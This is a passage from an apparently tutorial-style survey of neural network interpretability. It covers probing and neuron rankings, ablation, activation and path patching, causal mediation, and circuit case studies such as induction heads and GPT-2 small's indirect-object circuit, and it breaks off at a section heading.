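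$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the correct label for word $x_i$. The first penalty pushes many weights to zero, so that a few neurons stand out. On its own it tends to keep just one of several neurons that carry the same information, and the second penalty counteracts this by spreading weight across the group. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues then sorted the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.

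Some neurons in the English–French system had an obvious theme. One responded most strongly to names of months, though its top ten words also included "presidential". Another responded most strongly to negations such as "no" and "nothing", and a third to numbers. Identifying months took only a couple of neurons, whereas identifying nouns and verbs took dozens.

The ranking was tested by setting some neurons to zero in the probe's input. Accuracy on English parts of speech fell from 93.5% to 69.8% when only the top 10% of neurons were kept, and to 15.8% when only the bottom 10% were kept. But a new probe trained on the bottom 10% alone reached 80.6%, against 89.1% for one trained on the top 10%, so a low rank doesn't show that a neuron lacks information about parts of speech. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag scores 91.6%, so even the full probe beat this baseline by only about two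 points.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warn that tests like this one confuse the quality of the probe with the quality of the neuron ranking. Researchers had usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, so a high score could reflect either one. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing each ranking with different probes. One ranking came from a linear probe, much as in Dalvi and colleagues' method. Another came from a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve and adds neurons one at a time, choosing the most informative at each step. A third used no probe and sorted neurons by how much their average value differs between labels, such as singular and plural nouns. They also tried each ranking in reverse, and a random order.

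The experiments tested these combinations of probe and neuron ranking in 156 settings, each defined by a language, a grammatical property and a layer of multilingual BERT. In about half of the settings, one probe did better with randomly chosen or supposedly useless neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked ones. The Gaussian probe often did better because it memorised words, as its low selectivity showed. In other settings it did worse because the neurons' values did not follow bell curves. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

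The rankings are still informative, since a given probe usually did best with the top-ranked neurons, worse with random ones and worst with the bottom-ranked ones. Under the ranking that needs no probe, grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But a fair comparison of rankings requires using the same probe for each, and it still only concerns which neurons encode a property. Antverg and Belinkov found that these neurons differ from the set the model uses.

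### Predicting activations from properties

Probe accuracies for different properties are hard to compare because the tasks have different labels and levels of difficulty. In the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues' probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The gap does not show that speaker identity matters more to the activations. A probe may also rely on a correlated property, such as word identity when it is trained to predict parts of speech.

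Shen and colleagues address both problems by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from a list of known properties, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the word and its grammatical role. They measure the share of variance in the activations that the regression leaves unexplained. Then they remove one group of properties, refit the regression, and see how much this share rises. The increase measures what that group contributes beyond all the others, on the same scale for every group.

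By this measure, speaker identity contributed less than speech sounds in the original wav2vec2, even though it was easier to decode. In a version trained further to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker. Speech sounds explained almost none of the variance in those layers, though a conventional probe could still decode them with fair accuracy. In BERT, words contributed more than grammar, but removing the grammatical properties made the prediction worse even when the words were kept. This is evidence against the idea that probes find grammar in BERT only because grammar correlates with particular words.

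A property can be decodable and still have little influence on the overall arrangement of the activations. Truong (2026) makes a related point in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. A decoder needs only some function that recovers a property, whereas using activations to judge which examples are alike requires the distances between them to reflect it. Shen and colleagues caution that a group's measured contribution depends on how many numbers describe it and how richly. They also call their method "observational rather than interventional". The share of variance a property explains therefore does not show whether, or how strongly, the property affects the output.

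### Decodable here, by this kind of reader

Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers, and as an audit for sensitive information. They ask researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, and repeat training with different random seeds and data splits. They also warn that a low score does not show that a property is absent, because a different probe might find it.

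Suppose the linear probe for occupations reaches 95% accuracy at "that" after layer 6, on occupations it never saw in training. The researcher can then conclude that the residual stream at this position linearly separates stereotypically female occupations from stereotypically male ones. The probe may still be picking up something correlated with the stereotype, such as how often each occupation appears in text, and ruling this out takes better-matched examples or an encoding probe. Testing whether any head or neuron uses the distinction when GPT-2 chooses between "she" and "he" requires experiments that change the activations. One such experiment is amnesic probing, which removes what a probe has found and measures the effect on the output.

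## The case for intervening on heads and neurons

Removing what a probe has found is one way to intervene on a model. Most other interventions change a head or a neuron directly, and the argument for them has four steps:

1. To explain a behaviour is to identify what it depends on.
2. To show that the behaviour depends on some part, one has to change that part, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes.
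3. In a neural network, researchers can do this exactly and repeat it as often as they like.
4. Claims about what a head or neuron does therefore require interventions on it.

The first step draws on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition of causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues use as their starting point. Under this definition, an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause but not without it. The second step comes from interventionism, a theory of causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner summarise it as the view that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed.

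Step three requires running the same sentence through the model with and without a change. A neuroscientist can silence cells with light or remove a gene, but cannot return the same brain to the same state and try again.

The case for intervening applies only to claims about what a head or neuron does, so a probe can still be enough to show that information is present. To hold the rest of the model fixed during an intervention, the researcher also has to freeze later heads and neurons, because changing an earlier one otherwise changes them too.

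### Two copies of the same number

A very small network shows why recording activations isn't enough. It has one input, $x$, and two units, A and B, which both copy it. The output is

$$y = 3A + 0B$$

A probe can recover $x$ perfectly from either unit. Either unit also predicts the output perfectly, because $y = 3A = 3B$ in every normal run. More data wouldn't help tell the units apart, since they have the same value on every possible input. Changing one unit at a time distinguishes their effects on the output, as the table shows for $x = 2$.

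| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A saliency score for the input doesn't distinguish between the units either. Gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 6 whichever unit carries $x$ to the output.

In this network, the weights, 3 and 0, show the effects of A and B without an intervention, as do the gradients of the output with respect to A and B. But in a transformer, a head affects the output both directly and through many later components, so no single weight gives its effect, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. The zero for B is also specific to this output. If the network had another output that used B, the same change would affect it.

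### What each rung supports

On Pearl's ladder of causation, probes and attention maps provide evidence of association, while ablation and patching provide evidence about interventions. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chat model that refuses requests to work out which claims the evidence at each rung supports. In the table, $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $y$ for whether the model refuses, and $do(h := \tilde{h})$ for overwriting the activations with a value the experimenter chose.

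| Rung | Question about refusal | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ differ from $p(y)$? | Overwriting this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result will hold for new jailbreaks. |
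| Counterfactual | For one prompt that did get past the model, which change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in that run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

The two-unit network shows how much $p(y \mid h)$ and $p(y \mid do(h))$ can differ. The output is 0 in every normal run where B is 0, but setting B to 0 when $x = 2$ leaves the output at 6.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A question on the counterfactual rung is what it would have answered if its activations at layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer from the observed run any hidden factors that helped produce it, make the change, and then work out the result with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching performs only the second of these three steps, because it comes without a causal model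 of how the hidden factors interact.

This restriction seems too strict for a single next-token prediction. The prompt and weights fully determine the scores, so nothing hidden has to be inferred, and rerunning the prompt with the change gives the answer for that run. The restriction matters more for broader claims, such as that a head was necessary, because we then have to specify what the rest of the model would have been doing without that head. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer.

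Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method could support. For instance, researchers wrote that a component "encodes" something when they had only patched it, or used causal verbs to describe probe results. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary for this and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

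### When does a model represent something?

Millière and Buckner reach a similar position from the philosophy of mind. They imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents it. They argue that a successful probe may likewise show only that information can be recovered from a network.

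According to mainstream philosophical theories, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature and influences behaviour in a task-relevant way. The model must also be able to get the feature wrong. Standard probes provide evidence only that the pattern carries the information. To show that the pattern influences behaviour, a researcher has to change it and observe what the model does. The change in behaviour should fit the hypothesis about what the pattern represents, and arbitrary disturbances shouldn't have the same effect.

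An intervention may also help show whether a model can misrepresent its input. If researchers replace one head's output on the nurse sentence with its output on the man sentence, and the model then predicts "he", the model responds as though the nurse sentence were about a man. This is at least close to misrepresenting the subject.

Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that nothing is left to explain once we know that a language model predicts the next token by multiplying matrices. They call this the re-description fallacy. The description is accurate, but it applies equally to every answer the model gives and doesn't explain how a given input leads to a given output.

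Their argument works against anyone who infers from a probe that a model represents something. It is weaker against researchers who claim only that a property is decodable, as many who use probes are careful to do.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is the oldest of these interventions. Early neural network researchers switched off units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. Today researchers usually replace one component's output with another value and let the rest of the model run as usual. The result depends on which value they choose.

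Zero ablation sets the output of a head or neuron to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant. For example, if a neuron's activation is between 4 and 6 on almost any text, setting it to zero removes its information but also gives later layers a value they hardly ever received in training.

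Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John together and then stops after "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Averaging over such sentences would have removed the identity of the names but kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

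An average may be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones has an average of 0, which corresponds to neither.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another prompt. The component does produce this value on that prompt, but combining it with the rest of a different run may still create a state the model would never reach without intervention.

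### Activation patching

A component may carry several kinds of information about a prompt, and zero ablation removes them all. Activation patching can isolate one kind by using two prompts that differ in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version would show where the model tracks the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" would show where it processes the landmark. Patching between versions that end in "the city of" and "the country of" could show what determines which fact the model recalls.

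The two prompts are called clean and corrupted. Researchers can patch in either direction. Denoising, which asks what is enough to restore the clean answer, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value.
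4. Compare the outputs of the two corrupted runs.

Noising swaps the two prompts. It puts a component's corrupted value into the clean run to find out what the clean answer needs. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the output measure, usually a logit difference, when the model runs on prompt $p$ and the component has the value it takes on prompt $q$. Then

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted})$$

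$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and that patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises it to 0. The denoising effect is 3. To compare prompts with different gaps, researchers usually divide by the whole gap:

$$\frac{0 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

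Patching the head recovered half the gap. In terms of probability, the right answer was about 20 times less likely than the wrong one before the patch, and the two were equally likely after it.

A score of 0.5 is ambiguous in a case like this. The head may have supplied information in favour of the right answer, or the patch may only have overwritten information that favoured the wrong one. An intervention that removed the model's preference between the two answers would also score 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately helps, because a patch that supplies the right answer should raise that answer's logit.

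Noising and denoising the same head often give different effects. If denoising a head has an effect of 3, but putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2, the noising effect is 1 and the interaction effect (noising minus denoising) is −2.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to explain how such differences arise. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary, because corrupting either one breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace" and does not respond.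 Restoring the neuron's own activation is enough to produce "Prize", because that activation was computed from both words in the clean run.

Redundancy has the opposite effect. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one of them (noising) changes nothing, whereas restoring either one in a corrupted run (denoising) brings the answer back. A researcher who only used noising would conclude that neither head mattered. Denoising scores are also easy to misread as shares of a whole. When an early head acts entirely through a later one, restoring either one may recover the full gap, in which case their scores add up to 2.

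Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them will reveal the components that deal with the specific person but miss any that recognise political leaders in general, because those do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend closely matched prompts for exploring a model. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to track, and patching all the components outside the circuit together to see whether the behaviour survives.

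Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) write in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that activation patching remains a central tool in the field, but they also show that patching components one at a time can miss interactions between them.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it, so the result doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A and B that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

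Path patching separates such cases by changing a single connection. Wang and colleagues introduced it with a sender, which is always a head, and one or more receivers, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Do the same on the new prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute from this.
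4. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs between the two, so their "direct" connection can pass through an MLP.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to a residual stream. Writing it out in full gives

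$$G = f_1\bigl(f_0(x_3) + x_2\bigr) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The four $x$'s are all the same input, but each belongs to a different path, so a researcher can corrupt one path and leave the others clean. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is $3(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12$. Patching $f_0$ entirely sets both $x_3$ and $x_1$ to 0 and lowers the output to 4. Corrupting only $x_3$, the path from $f_0$ through $f_1$, gives 6, while corrupting only $x_1$, the direct path from $f_0$, gives 10. So of the total drop of 8, 6 comes through $f_1$ and 2 comes directly from $f_0$. These two effects add up to the total because both functions are linear, but in a real transformer they may not.

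This makes it possible to test an explanation of a mechanism as a whole. One lists the paths that the explanation counts as important, feeds a different input into all the others, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turn this into a percentage:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the listed paths clean}}{\text{average change with no paths clean}}$$

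They used a version of this score to test Elhage and colleagues' account of how small transformers continue a repeated text. In the simplest form of that account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it. A second-layer head, called an induction head, uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed to prediction on ordinary web text. Including the paths by which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the figure to 48.6%.

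The account was right that those paths matter, but it left out most of what the heads were doing. Looking at attention maps would not have revealed this. This result supports the case for intervening more than confirming the account would have, because it shows that an experiment can count against an explanation that seemed convincing.

### The origin in mediation analysis

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to find out how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. The drug's total effect on the illness then combines a direct effect with an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated heads and neurons as mediators between a model's input and its output. They criticised probing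 for having no connection to the model's predictions, and saliency methods for typically ignoring its internal structure.

Their output measure was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For the nurse sentence, this ratio is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises it to about 13.1, and the total effect is the proportional change:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

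The indirect effect through one neuron is the change in the model's output when the input is still the nurse sentence but the neuron is given the value it has in the man sentence. The direct effect is the change when the input is the man sentence but the neuron is held at its value from the nurse sentence. Both effects were measured on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 occupations.

The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared a stereotypical continuation with an anti-stereotypical one. The intervention replaced a head's attention weights instead of its output, so it tested the effect of where the head attends and excluded changes in the information it reads there. In GPT-2 small, intervening on only 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

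Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that "natural indirect effect", a term from mediation analysis, has two definitions. If the clean prompt counts as the treatment, Pearl's definition gives the denoising effect, while the definition they adopt from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gives the noising effect. Two papers can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same head without either having made a mistake.

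### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much denoising results depend on the details of the method. In the sentences about Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 small copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Patching missed most of these heads when the second "John" was corrupted, but almost every variant of the method revealed all three when the first mentions of the two names were corrupted. The results differ because the two corruptions remove different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is correct, whereas changing the earlier names removes the names themselves, so patching then finds the heads that handle them.

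Results also depend on other choices that should make no difference. To find where a model recalls a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, one can replace the subject with a similar one, like the Colosseum, or add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Both methods are meant to remove the same fact. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16. When the subject was replaced instead, this peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out.

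Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, and so disrupts its mechanisms as well as removing information. They checked this on the three name-copying heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise wherever a suitable replacement exists.

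Patching several layers together can also exaggerate how localised a behaviour is. Earlier work on factual recall restored blocks of neighbouring MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For blocks of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring a block may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. In either case, the effect of restoring a block can't be attributed to its middle layer.

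The choice of output measure also affects which heads an intervention detects. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the model less likely to output the right name. Measuring probability can miss such heads, because probability cannot fall below zero. If the corrupted prompt gives the right name a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03, however harmful the head. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability detected neither head, while measuring logit difference still detected both.

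Zhang and Nanda also prefer logit difference because it cancels the contribution of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head makes the model more likely to produce a name but doesn't affect which one. Logit difference therefore suits a study of why the model predicts Mary rather than John. A study of how the model predicts that a name should come next would need a different measure, because logit difference would hide the relevant heads.

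## What interventions on heads and neurons have found

Researchers switched off single units of language models before Vig and colleagues patched heads in GPT-2. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues did this to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. Their study remains one of the clearest demonstrations of a behaviour that depends on very few neurons.

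### Two units for singular and plural

A verb must agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The boys near the car greet the guy". Lakretz and colleagues set each of the network's 1,300 hidden units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still chose the right verb form over the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently reduced accuracy on the hardest sentences to around chance when set to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a dash for a drop of less than ten points.

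| Subject and intervening noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, no noun between | 100 | – | – |
| Plural subject, plural noun | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Plural subject, singular noun | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Singular subject, no noun between | 100 | – | – |
| Singular subject, singular noun | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

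Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988 made little difference, so testing only natural sentences would not have revealed its role.

The network can do without either unit when no noun comes between the subject and the verb, so it must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the other units, and it could predict the subject's number shortly after the subject. Once a second noun with a different number appeared, the probe predicted that noun's number instead, while the two number units kept the subject's number until the verb.

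Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb. Its unusually strong connections to the number units keep new nouns from overwriting what those units have stored. The evidence for this role is weaker because it comes mainly from weights and recorded activity. Removing unit 1150 alone did not reduce accuracy to chance, although removing a group of syntax-related units did lower it.

Researchers have since traced subject-verb agreement in transformers too. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes a study in which a single circuit in Gemma 2B handled agreement in both English and Spanish.

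### How many heads a model can lose

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from an English–French translation model. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 96 heads. Removing them one at a time changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, four of which were improvements. Most layers also worked about as well with one head as with all 16. However, the decoder, which writes the translation, is connected to the source sentence by several attention layers, and keeping only the best head in the last of these lowered the model's BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

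Michel and colleagues then removed multiple heads at once from across the whole model. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Many heads that seem dispensable individually therefore can't all be removed together. They chose which heads to remove first by estimating each head's importance from gradients, which worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

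*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* removed a much larger share of heads from an English–Russian model. It multiplied each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate, penalised open gates, and continued to train the encoder. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU when 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed. A version trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU when all but four were removed. The last heads to be removed mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. Kadem and Zheng mistakenly list the heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in this study, when they were among the most important.

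Because the encoder kept learning, the remaining heads could take over work from the lost ones, and some that had attended to neighbouring words did begin to track syntax. The result shows that a translation encoder can work with ten heads, but the original encoder may have relied on many more. Michel and colleagues did not retrain their model, and its score fell to around 30 when they kept only 20% of the encoder's heads.

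With this much redundancy, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a head is idle.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, do a recognisable job on almost any text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify them by running models on repeated random tokens and checking for this pattern:

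$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

Induction heads help a model complete "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name occurs several times. But after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models that had acquired induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on small models, of up to six layers, to find out how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with attention heads but no MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed, but the ablations were not enough to establish that they were the main source.

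Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. Their evidence for those models is that induction heads and most in-context learning appear in the same short period early in training, but a third factor might produce both. To test this, they changed the architecture of some small models. A one-layer transformer normally cannot form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in successive layers. When they let each token's key include information from the previous token, one-layer models could form induction heads, and in-context learning appeared as well.

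*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the ablations to larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before the ablation but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the damage did not come just from setting many heads to zero.

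### How GPT-2 small picks "Mary"

The standard example of a circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model that is now several years old and tiny by current standards. The circuit explains why the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the model actually predicts the right name.

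Finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Role | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
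| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
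| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers are removed |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching from sentences with three unrelated names, starting at the output and working backwards.

Wang and colleagues began with the direct paths to the logits from heads at the token "to". Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. To check that the three helpful heads copy whatever they attend to, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads scored 98% when the sign was reversed, so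 they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, that affect whether the name movers attend to "Mary" or "John". Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John".

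The next patches targeted the values that the S-inhibition heads read there. Two heads that attend to the first "John" (duplicate token heads) and two that attend to "went" (induction heads) had a marked effect. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads with similar but less clear attention patterns. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified the two previous token heads. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only after they removed all three name movers and repeated the patches to the logits.

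### A pointer to the first "John"

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names changes where "John" first occurs but not which name is repeated. Replacing both names with random ones does the reverse. The results fit a simple sum:

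$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it points to the other name. The token signal $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The output then favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

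The position signal thus matters more than the name itself, and further patches showed that it comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing only the position signal in those heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names had less than 8%. The model uses the position signal as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues do not know exactly how the model represents this position, but it seems to be relative, because adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

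*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, represents the two signals in an explicit causal model. Researchers can then test whether a method finds the S-inhibition heads that carry each signal.

### Faithful, complete and minimal?

To test the whole account, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. They then applied three tests:

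- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set of heads $K$ removed from both the circuit and the model. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
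- Minimality: for every head $v$ there should be a set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference. Every head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness matters because a model may have two separate routes to the same answer. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful. But if that route were removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail, while the model would still produce the answer using the other route.

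The minimality scores vary widely. With the other three induction heads removed, removing head 5.5 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. The largest effect found for removing backup head 11.9 was a drop from 0.45 to 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and the less clear-cut heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would have seemed the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But it was much easier to show that this circuit was incomplete, since removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough.

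All three tests left the MLPs running. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together reversed the model's preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose role the account doesn't explain.

### What a saliency map or a probe would leave out

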